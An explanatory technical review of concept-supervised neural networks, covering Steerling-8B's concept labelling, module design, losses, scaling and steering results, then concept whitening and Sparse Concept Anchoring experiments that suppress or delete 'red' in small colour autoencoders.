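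This test needs a set of true labels, as do the scores of Parisini and colleagues. Machine-made labels can reduce the work of training a bottleneck, but checking what its variables represent still requires some examples carefully labelled by people. A keyword search that always marks debts as red makes a consistent error, as ChatGPT did with birds, and the resulting variable would appear correct on a test set labelled by the same search.

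## Concept supervision throughout language-model pretraining

The bottleneck models tested on birds and X-rays choose among a few fixed answers, but a generative model has to produce a whole image, protein or text, which no list of labelled concepts can fully describe. Concept bottleneck generative models therefore place unlabelled variables beside the labelled ones, and add a loss that pushes the two groups' vectors toward right angles with each other so that they carry different information.

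Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, built a concept layer into models that learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. Their models had 24 million to 3 billion parameters and predicted sequences about as well as ordinary models. Setting a concept by hand changed the corresponding property of the generated proteins three times as much as baseline methods. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies concept bottlenecks to text and reports the same accuracy as an ordinary model on classification data sets with more than 500,000 examples. But *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that these text models serve one task at a time and need another language model to generate their concepts.

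Steerling-8B applies concept labels to general-purpose pretraining. Guide Labs announced the model in February 2026 after training it on 1.35 trillion tokens (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest public language model designed to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the developers Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they made the labels, trained the model and measured the tradeoffs.

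### Labelling the whole corpus

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a pretraining corpus, so Madsen and colleagues built one with a pipeline called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering features such as its subject, purpose and tone. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups, placing "missing pet" and "missing dog" together, for example. Mistral Small rated the coherence of each group, the researchers discarded about 17,000 groups, and the model then named the rest. After merging near-duplicates and adding about 130 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment-related topics, the researchers had 33,732 concepts.

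To label the full corpus, the researchers trained a much smaller annotator on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. It uses a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector, then predicts which concepts apply. They ran it on about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. This took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, which is 2.4% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B.

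An automatic annotator labelled every chunk of Steerling-8B's corpus, so the results do not show what would happen if labels covered only 1% of the text. However, the annotator's training set was only 0.02% of the chunks it went on to label, which suggests that a small labelled sample can be used to train an annotator instead of the main model. The main model would then inherit the annotator's mistakes.

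Mistral Small also rated the labels, from 1 (the concept is absent) to 5 (it is central to the chunk). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. On 597,000 chunks that the annotator had not seen in training, its predictions averaged 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, although it includes surface-level mentions, and report that 95.5% of chunks had an average rating of at least 2. This is not the share of correct labels, since a chunk whose four labels score 5, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2 even though three of them are false.

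The model that gave the ratings also wrote the tags, so it may have repeated its own errors. People who rated small samples of tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is somewhat reassuring. But none of these ratings measure missing labels. The annotator can assign only a limited number of concepts to each chunk, so it probably misses some in passages that touch on many subjects.

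A separate study tested whether people recognise the concepts behind the names. For each concept c, the researchers listed the words w with the highest lift, defined as P(w | c)/P(w). If "crimson" makes up 0.1% of the words in chunks labelled "red" but only 0.001% of all words, its lift is 100. Nine people judged the lists for 100 concepts without seeing the names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent or noisy words in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts at most 2.72. The machine-made names thus fit their word lists well, but the study did not test whether the annotator attaches a concept to the right chunks, which matters more for deciding where a network stores it.

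### How the concept module works

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, so it learns to restore tokens hidden at random. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the positions within a block in any order. The concept module does not depend on masked diffusion, and Madsen and colleagues also tested it in ordinary next-token models.

The module sits between the transformer's last layer and the output matrix W, which turns the final hidden vector h into a score, or logit, for every possible token. A small network f reads h and assigns a probability kᵢ to each of the 33,732 known concepts. A second network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels, and gives probabilities uⱼ. Each concept also has a trainable vector, called its embedding: Kᵢ for a known concept and Uⱼ for an unknown one. The module computes

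k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ

and puts whatever is left over into a residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The output matrix then receives

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Because W is linear, the logit of a token y splits into three parts:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose h = (0.9, 0.7) and the only active known concept is "red", with probability 0.8 and embedding (1, 0). Then k̂ = (0.8, 0). If û = (0, 0.5), the residual is (0.1, 0.2). For the token "crimson" with W_y = (2, 1), the known concepts contribute 1.6 to the logit, the unknown ones 0.5 and the residual 0.4. The total is 2.5, the same logit that h gives without the module.

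Since ε is defined as the remainder, h̄ always equals h when the model runs normally. Replacing the embedding of "red" with a random vector would leave every output unchanged, because ε would compensate. So the decomposition is exact whether or not the concepts mean anything, and the module is not strictly a bottleneck. Training breaks this identity by randomly dropping ε, initially at a rate of 10%, and by sometimes replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones. These steps push the network to put information into the concepts.

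A true bottleneck would omit the residual, ε. Omitting it from a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the validation loss throughout training and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept it. As with the bird photos, most of the harm came from forcing every prediction through the concepts.

The labels also do not fix a concept's direction in advance. They assign "red" a row of the embedding table, but the vector in that row is learned during training, as the direction is with a trainable auxiliary head. The network f detects "red" with its own weights, and no pretraining loss requires those weights to match the embedding K_red.

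Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own embedding. However, the embeddings of the 33,732 known concepts cannot all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, and the unknown concepts bring the total to 134,928. Some embeddings must overlap, so some interference between concepts remains.

### Turning a chunk's label into a training signal

The labels are coarse. They apply to a chunk of a hundred tokens or more, but the module gives each token t its own probability kₜ for a concept. Training combines these with the rule

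P = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − kₜ)

If the tokens were independent, P would be the probability that at least one carries the concept. For example, the tokens "a", "red" and "door" might have probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the concept "red". The probability that none carries it is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216, so P = 0.784. The concept loss is −ln P = 0.24 if the chunk has the label and −ln(1 − P) = 1.53 if it does not.

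Each kₜ is the logistic function of a score zₜ. When the label is positive, a training step raises each score in proportion to the gradient kₜ(1 − P)/P, which is 0.03 for "a", 0.19 for "red" and 0.06 for "door". The score rises most for the token whose kₜ is already highest, so training can turn a coarse label into a precise one if kₜ starts out somewhat higher for the token that matters.

If the label is missing, the step lowers each score in proportion to kₜ. For the token "red" this is 0.70, or 3.6 times the push a correct label would give. Steerling-8B's concept loss treats every unlabelled concept as absent, which the annotator's training avoided.

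The rule has two other weaknesses. First, a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.01 each give P = 0.63, so a chunk can match its label without any single token having a high probability. Second, the product covers only the tokens hidden during training. If three tokens refer to red and each is hidden with probability 0.2, all three remain visible in 0.8³ = 51% of cases. The loss then raises the probability of "red" at other hidden positions, even though the tokens there may be unrelated to the colour.

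### The other losses and what they reach

Two further losses train the unknown concepts. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between û and the target h − k̂*, where k̂* is the sum of the embeddings of the labelled concepts. If û equals this target, the residual is k̂* − k̂, which is zero only when the predicted concepts also match the labels. Because the pretraining labels apply to whole chunks, k̂* is presumably the same for every token in a chunk, whether or not the token expresses those concepts.

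The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of k̂ and every coordinate of û. A value of zero rules out linear dependence but not other kinds. The loss also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so halving both k̂ and û would reduce it to a sixteenth without making them any less correlated.

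All the losses have a weight of 1. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the network for unknown concepts, so only the language-modelling and concept losses shape the transformer. Since the concept loss is applied after the last layer, it affects earlier layers only through backpropagation. An early layer can represent "red" in any direction, or in several, as long as later layers make it readable at the end.

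The model also needed to receive correct concepts for much of pretraining. This technique, called teacher forcing, always replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones at first, then does so less often. In the 1.5-billion-parameter tests, Madsen and colleagues compared reducing the replacement rate to 50% with reducing it to zero. Capability was the same, but Mistral Small rated how well each embedding's most strongly promoted tokens fitted the concept's name, and the average was about 3.7 out of 5 with 50% and 2.6 with zero. Predicting the right labels was evidently not enough to give the embeddings their intended meaning.

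### The cost in matched training runs

To measure the module's effect on loss, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models with and without it. The transformers had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss, L*. They then fitted the power law L* = aC^α, where C is the total computation, including the module's own. They used a separate fit to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

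| Model | Exponent α | Estimated remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues summarise the performance penalty of adding concepts as a small, fixed offset for each type of model. This offset is a difference between exponents (0.010 for next-token models and 0.019 for diffusion models), so it does not show how much higher the loss of a model with concepts is for a given amount of computation. Taken literally, the exponents imply that loss falls faster with the module. Thirty times more computation would lower the loss of a next-token model by 18% without concepts and 21% with them.

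The researchers do not take this as a real advantage. Their concept list has the same length for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore have an unusually high loss, which leaves more room for improvement as size increases. The estimates of the remaining loss also suggest that the advantage is not real, because a module that only adds constraints has no obvious way to remove 0.7 nats of unpredictability from the data. The fit probably shows a faster rate of improvement only because the module handicaps the small models.

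The module also changes how much model size should grow with computation. For next-token models, when computation increases a hundredfold, the best model size increases about 11 times without concepts and 17 times with them. The smallest models may again account for part of this difference.

These experiments are good evidence that the relative penalty for adding concepts does not grow over the range tested. They are weaker evidence about models with 8 billion parameters, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times the computation of the largest budget tested and there is no matching model without concepts. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, against 2.61 predicted from the smaller models. Those models also had the concept module, so the small error shows that their behaviour extrapolates well but does not measure the penalty for adding concepts.

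### Do larger models use the concepts better?

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability: concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and concept alignment. Concept contribution is the share of a logit, calculated using absolute values, that comes from concepts instead of the residual. Concept alignment is Mistral Small's rating of how well an embedding's top tokens fit the concept's name. All four measures improved with more computation in both types of model, although computation alone explained only 50% to 75% of the variation between runs. Increasing model size mainly improved the two losses, while training on more tokens mainly improved alignment.

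The table compares the values predicted from smaller models with Steerling-8B's values at three stages of training. Mid-training is a shorter run on selected data after pretraining, and instruction tuning teaches the model to answer requests. The predictions are for the mid-trained model.

| Measure | Predicted | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
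| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of accurate detection because the loss averages over 33,732 concepts, almost all of them absent from any given chunk. In the test of the annotator, chunks had about eight predicted concepts each. If that is typical, a model that gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022. The share of correct predictions for common and rare concepts would be more informative.

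Concept contribution has a different problem because it counts known and unknown concepts together. In the "crimson" example it is (1.6 + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.84, and it would be the same if the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 2.0. So a contribution of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the prediction comes from known concepts, which the unknown ones outnumber three to one.

Alignment is the most relevant measure here, because no pretraining loss directly ties an embedding to particular words. A rating near 3.8 means that the tokens fall between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. The model that gave the ratings also named the concepts, but the human study gives some reason to trust its judgement of word lists.

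### Late instability and its repair

The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7. Two schedules had changed by then. The typical share of hidden tokens had grown steadily from 20% toward 80%, leaving the model with little context, and teacher forcing had become less frequent, so the output depended more on predicted concepts. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the known and unknown concepts came to hold overlapping information. This explanation fits the timing, but they did not repeat the run with only one schedule changed. Their smaller tests had not shown this problem.

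The heavier masking probably harmed capability too. The model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, peaked around the middle of pretraining and then fell by about a quarter. When training continued briefly from the final checkpoint, masking at uniformly random rates raised the score from 0.298 to 0.416, while heavy masking lowered it to 0.280.

Mid-training used another 150 billion tokens to repair both problems. During this run, teacher forcing for the known concepts fell from 50% to zero, so by the end every concept entering the output was the model's own prediction. Under these conditions the old independence loss did not constrain the residual, so the researchers replaced it with two terms, one to separate the unknown concepts from the known ones and another to do the same for the residual. They also returned to uniform masking, dropped the residual three times as often,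 and let each token use at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. The independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55.

It is hard to tell which change helped, because a final training phase in smaller diffusion models cut the independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10 without the second term. That phase introduced similar limits on the number of active concepts, along with other changes. The repair did not last through instruction tuning. The independence loss rose to 2.86, higher than its peak during pretraining, even though this stage kept the interpretability losses. Madsen and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest that concepts behave differently in conversations. Anyone placing concepts during pretraining therefore has a reason to measure them again after every later stage.

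### Steering through a concept's embedding

If K_red represents "red" inside the network, adding it to the activations should make the model write about red things. Madsen and colleagues scaled a concept's embedding to length one, multiplied it by a strength γ and added it to the hidden vector at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Mistral Small rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The table gives averages over 72 random concepts. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either is low.

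| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly made the concepts appear, but a simple prompt gave a better balance at the pretrained stage. For about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, the module's own probability stayed near zero at every steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such injections from training. The module's design suggests a more specific reason, which is that the labels gave each of these concepts a detector and an embedding without making the two agree. The injection also reaches the last layer, whose output f reads, so f evidently did not respond to the concept's own embedding.

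Mid-training addressed this with four short phases on about 400 million tokens, each labelled with the concepts that the token itself expressed. These phases injected a concept's embedding and applied two new losses. One, −log k, raised the module's probability for that concept, and the other raised the total probability of the words with the highest lift for it. In a separate run of 10 billion tokens, adding the steering phases increased the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and barely changed the benchmark scores. Some of this gain may come from vocabulary alone, because the second loss directly rewards a list of words.

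These token-level labels covered only 0.03% of all training tokens, making them the closest Steerling-8B comes to a test of sparse supervision. But dense chunk labels had already shaped the concepts, so the result shows that a few precise labels can improve an existing concept, not that they can establish one.

For suppression, the method injects the embedding with a negative sign and also lowers the logits of tokens that point along it. Plain subtraction would raise the logits of tokens pointing the other way. With a concept about publishing, for example, it promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore change a token's logit to

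ℓ_v − s · max(0, W_v·e)

where e is the concept's embedding scaled to length one and s is the strength. This removes words from the output, but the network may still represent the concept and use it in other ways. The steering scores above measure only amplification.

### Comparison with other language models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The averages cover seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after.

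| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scored about 6 points below the average of the other models, or roughly 10% lower, as the developers say. After instruction tuning, the gap was about 12 points, or 26%. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B before instruction tuning and 21 points higher afterwards.

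The comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of concept supervision. The other models had more computation, but Steerling-8B had newer data than the oldest of them, and its developers changed the mid-training mixture after seeing weak results in mathematics and code. They attribute much of that weakness to heavy masking and a shortage of suitable data during pretraining. The comparison shows that a model can be fairly capable with concept supervision throughout pretraining, but the matched runs are better evidence of whether and how much that supervision reduces performance.

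### An outside test

Guide Labs carried out all the experiments on Steerling-8B described so far. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested whether editing the released model's concept activations could correct its mistakes. They used 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a medical or safety hazard. Before any edits, the model detected 47 of the 132 hazards in cases written by physicians and missed 85. Setting the 20 most relevant concepts to zero corrected 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the detections. This was not significantly different from setting random concepts to zero, which corrected 26 and lost 29.

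The mid-trained model uses at most 32 of its 33,732 known concepts for each token, so about 99.9% of them are inactive by design. Basu and colleagues point out that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01 and conclude that the concepts have little influence on the output, but the few active concepts could still contribute a lot.

The task was also a poor fit for the model. Before any edits, it flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Its baseline answers were randomly sampled, and the random edits changed them about as much as resampling would have. After those edits, the model flagged a third of the 132 hazardous cases. If each answer had been a new random draw with that probability of flagging the case, about 28 misses would have become detections and 31 detections would have become misses, close to the 26 and 29 observed.

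Basu and colleagues also edited activations inside the module, so they did not test the steering method that Madsen and colleagues evaluated, which injects embeddings through the layers. Their result is still weak evidence against the module. If the model's answers had depended on the concepts most closely linked to a hazard, changing those concepts should have had a more specific effect than changing random ones.

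## Fixing a concept to a chosen direction in an autoencoder

Two methods for smaller networks fix a concept's direction in advance, which Steerling-8B's labels do not do. Concept whitening rotates a layer's activations until examples of a concept lie along a chosen axis. Sparse Concept Anchoring uses an anchor loss.

### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one normalisation layer of an image classifier with a module that works in two steps. It first whitens the activations by computing

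ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

where μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Every coordinate of ψ(z) then has variance 1 and no correlation with the others. This remains true after any rotation, so the module can also apply a rotation that lines up chosen axes with concepts. It looks for perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k that maximise

Σⱼ (the mean of qⱼ·ψ(z) over the examples of concept j)

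Whitening can separate concepts that rotation alone cannot. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and the activations for two concepts are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, and rotating both would not change it. One whitening matrix W has about 1.49 on its diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere. Because W stretches the directions in which activations vary little, it turns the two activations into the perpendicular vectors (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24). With real data, the concepts become only roughly perpendicular.

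During training, the task loss updates the classifier while the rotation stays fixed, and after every 20 batches the concept examples update only the rotation. The examples therefore turn the layer so that the chosen axis points toward the concept's average activation, but they never train the network to gather the concept into one place.

The method needs a set of examples for each concept, but these can come from a separate data set, so the main training data needs no concept labels. Chen and colleagues tested it on scene classifiers, using as concepts 80 kinds of object cropped from another collection of photos. They inserted the module into already trained classifiers and trained for one more epoch, with three randomly chosen concepts per run. Across four network designs, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. The unmodified classifiers apparently did not get the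 extra epoch, so the comparison could hide a small loss of accuracy caused by the module.

In a test with seven concepts, activations for images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 with whitening. The similarity was also about 0.74 with an auxiliary loss that trained one coordinate to recognise each concept. So a coordinate can match its label even when the activations for different concepts point in similar directions.

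Chen and colleagues tested whether the classifier used the axes by shuffling the values along one axis between images and measuring how much the loss rose. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the classifier worse at recognizing airfields but hardly affected how well it recognized bedrooms. An axis can also represent different things in different layers. In the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background.

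Whitening's main drawback is that it removes all correlation between coordinates, even though concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" occur together. Chen and colleagues suggest whitening only between groups of related concepts. An anchor loss does not have this drawback.

### The losses in Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski tested their method on an autoencoder with a few hundred weights. An encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1, into an activation z with four or five coordinates, and a decoder rebuilds the colour from z. The total loss for a colour x and its reconstruction ŷ is

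L = ‖x − ŷ‖² + λ_sep Ω_sep + Σ λ_c Ω_c

where Ω_sep acts on every example and the terms Ω_c place particular concepts.

The network divides each activation z by its length and passes the result, ẑ = z/‖z‖, to the decoder. The normalized activations lie on the unit sphere, so ẑ·v is the cosine of the angle between an activation and a unit direction v. The losses are also computed on ẑ.

The separation loss stops activations from crowding into a small part of the sphere. It is the average, over all pairs of examples in a batch, of

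(ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰

For a cosine of 0.99 this is 0.37, but for 0.9 it is only 0.00003, so the loss pushes apart only vectors that point in almost the same direction. A batch of 64 colours has 2,016 pairs. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, using this loss in a language model would probably require comparing only a sample of the activations.

Four further losses position concepts. In the table, D is a set of coordinates reserved for a concept.

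| Loss | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ·v | Labelled examples | Pulls toward v |
| Subspace | Sum of ẑᵢ² for i outside D | Labelled examples | Pulls into the coordinates D |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, ẑ·v) | All examples | Pushes at least 90 degrees from v |
| Anti-subspace | Sum of ẑᵢ² for i in D | All examples | Pushes out of the coordinates D |

For ẑ = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0, 0), the anchor loss is 0.4. The subspace loss for the first two coordinates is zero because the vector lies in the subspace they span, and the anti-subspace loss for the first coordinate is 0.36.

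The attractive losses ignore unlabelled examples, so a red example without a label feels no pull in either direction. The repulsive losses act on everything, including red. If pure red has its label in 8% of its appearances, as in these experiments, the average loss that an anchor with weight λ_a and an anti-subspace term with weight λ_s place on it is

0.08λ_a(1 − c) + λ_s c²

where c = ẑ·v. This is smallest at c = 0.04λ_a/λ_s, or at c = 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. With λ_a = 0.1, the repulsive weight has to fall to 0.004 or below before red can settle exactly on its axis. The calculation leaves out the reconstruction loss, but it shows why strong repulsion has to fade if the labels are sparse.

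### How many labels the experiments used

For each colour it drew, the training program added the label "red" with probability

p = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red therefore had an 8% chance of being labelled each time it appeared, and a mid-orange (r = 1, g = 0.5, b = 0) had a 0.8% chance. The program drew a new random number each time, so the same colour could have a label in one batch and not in the next.

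Each run used 83 ± 8 labels, which Fraser and Wielopolski give as 0.09% of 96,064 training samples. The samples are 1,501 batches of 64, drawn with replacement from a grid of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times. The 0.09% is therefore the share of appearances that had a label, not the share of colours. By the formula, pure red should account for about 15 of the labels in a run, and about 30 of the 512 colours (6%) should get a label at least once.

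The distinction matters for language models because they see most passages only once or a few times. Labelling 0.09% of appearances would therefore mean labelling about 0.09% of the passages, a much smaller share of the distinct examples than was labelled for the autoencoder. Colours also vary smoothly along three dimensions, so moving one reddish colour tends to move its neighbours in the same direction, and most of the labels not given to pure red are given to such neighbours.

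### Changing the weights during training

Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments. Instead, they plotted the activations during training and adjusted each weight's schedule by hand. Some fixed weights might still work, and later experiments with a small transformer needed fewer schedules.

The experiments used two main designs. The anchored design uses only attraction and the general separation loss. Its separation weight stayed at 0.01 for the first half of training and then fell to zero, while the anchor weight peaked around the middle. The isolated design adds repulsion to clear an axis for red. According to the notebook *Experiment 2.9.1*, the anti-subspace weight fell from 0.25 at the start to 0.003 at step 750. The anchor became dominant at around step 200.

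In both designs, every loss weight except the one for reconstruction reached zero at step 1,425, so about the last 75 steps trained only on reconstruction. This is a very short test of whether the concept drifts after supervision stops. *Experiment 2.4.1* reports that the anchored design's average anchor loss on validation colours was 0.0029 after these steps. A single vector with that loss would be about 4 degrees from v. In the isolated design, the average loss corresponds to about 3 degrees, and the worst of 60 runs to about 14.

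The autoencoders also reconstructed colours almost perfectly. Validation error never exceeded 0.0001 in the anchored runs, and the highest error in an isolated run was 0.0023. These results show that anchoring is compatible with good reconstruction, but not how much it would degrade a network that needs all its capacity. The experiments had no matching set of autoencoders without the anchor, and the task was easy enough that a small loss of capability might not have appeared.

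### Suppressing red

Fraser and Wielopolski trained each design 60 times with different random seeds. The anchored autoencoder had four coordinates, with red anchored at v = (1, 0, 0, 0), and one hidden layer of 16 units in both the encoder and the decoder. A subspace loss also drew vibrant (bright and saturated) colours toward the first two coordinates, using another 108 ± 11 labels. This arranged the hues in a circle and made the plots easier to read. A model without this loss gave similar results, with suppression raising the error for red by 0.23.

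To suppress red, the researchers subtracted the component along v from ẑ, but only when that component was positive. The encoder places pure red almost exactly along v, so very little of its activation remains, and the decoder's output then depends mostly on its own biases. If these produce mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for pure red is

[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²]/3 = 1/4

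The researchers call 1/4 a theoretical bound, but the measured error was 0.284, so 1/4 is better understood as an estimate. Comparing the error with this estimate is also a weak test of the explanation, because the model output dark grey, and every grey from black to two-thirds of full brightness gives an error between 0.22 and 0.33 for pure red.

How much other colours suffer depends on their angle to v. If θ is that angle, suppression moves an activation by a distance of cos θ. If the decoder is roughly linear, its output moves in proportion, and because the error is squared,

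error ∝ cos²θ

Fraser and Wielopolski compared the error with a formula for how similar two colours look, rather than with the measured angles. They assumed that training had made cos θ match this similarity. For fully bright and saturated colours, the similarity to red falls evenly from 1 at red to 0 at hues 90 degrees away. The table scales the predicted curve to match pure red.

| Colour | Hue difference | Similarity | Predicted error | Measured error |
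|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0° | 1 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Orange | 30° | 0.67 | 0.126 | 0.154 |
| Yellow | 60° | 0.33 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| Lime | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

In this model, the squared similarity explained 99% of the variation in error across the test colours (R² = 0.99). The curve has the right shape but underestimates the damage to orange and yellow. The cos² relation is therefore an approximation, not a guaranteed upper limit on side effects. The factor multiplying cos²θ depends on the decoder and can vary across the sphere. Pure red also moves by a distance of almost 1, and the decoder may not stay linear over such a large change.

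### Deleting red from the weights

Suppression leaves the network's weights intact, so anyone who runs the model can turn suppression off. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the encoder weights and bias that produce the first coordinate, along with the decoder weights applied to it. In *Experiment 2.9.1*, removing the coordinate from the network altogether had exactly the same effect.

The table gives the errors after each intervention, for the model the researchers selected for each design. Before the interventions, the errors were all between 0 and about 0.001.

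| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, ablation | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.001 | 0.342 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
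| Purple | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

#### Why the anchored design lost cyan

In the anchored model, ablation destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. The anchor loss draws red toward one end of the axis but doesn't keep other colours away from the opposite end. On the circle of hues, red lies at (1, 0), lime at (0, 1), cyan at (−1, 0) and purple at (0, −1). Setting the first coordinate to zero moves both red and cyan to (0, 0) but leaves lime and purple where they were. Ablation also raised cyan's error by 0.25 in the model without the subspace loss, so the network placed cyan opposite red even without labels for vibrant colours.

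Suppression spared cyan only because it ignored negative components. The plain projection formula, z − (z·v)v, would have removed cyan's component too. The anchored model's good result therefore means that red shared the positive half of the first axis only with related colours such as orange and pink, not that the whole axis held only red.

Two of the researchers' earlier notebooks address this problem. *Experiment 2.6* treated the whole axis as the concept of warmth and deleted it on purpose, so high error was expected at both ends. *Experiment 2.8* added an anti-anchor loss at (−1, 0, 0, 0) to push colours away from the end opposite red. In the one model it trained, that end was empty and cyan survived ablation, but the median error across all colours rose from 0.00001 to 0.044 and most greys became much too bright. Various pinks, greys and greens had moved to red's side of the axis, so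 they also lost a component they needed.

*Experiment 2.9* attributes the failure to too many constraints for such a small network, and proposes more coordinates and more layers. A more specific reason may be that four coordinates are too few. Because all activations have length 1, four coordinates can vary in only three independent ways, the same number as a colour. Deleting a coordinate and normalising again leaves only two, so no four-dimensional model could keep all the non-red colours distinct, regardless of its training losses. With five coordinates, three would remain after the deletion.

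#### The isolated design

The final version used five coordinates and two hidden layers of 10 units on each side. It combined the anchor with an anti-subspace loss on the first coordinate and an anti-anchor loss at the end opposite red. Ablation in the selected model raised the error for red to 0.343 without raising the error for cyan. The errors for orange and pink still rose, as expected if those colors are partly red.

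This design differs from the anchored one in width, depth and losses, so comparing them does not show how much the repulsion contributed. The repulsive losses need no extra labels, but they require a coordinate that the other colours don't need. One coordinate in five is a large share, whereas one direction in a language model's residual stream would be a tiny one.

To predict the error for red after ablation, Fraser and Wielopolski assume that the output is a random colour whose three values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average of (1 − r)² is then 1/3, as are the averages of g² and b², so the expected error is

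(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/3

The measured 0.343 is close to this, but again other outputs would fit. Turning red into black, yellow or magenta gives an error of exactly 1/3. In the anchored model, the error for red after ablation was 1/3 to six decimal places, which a random colour would be very unlikely to produce, so that model probably turned red into one of these three colours.

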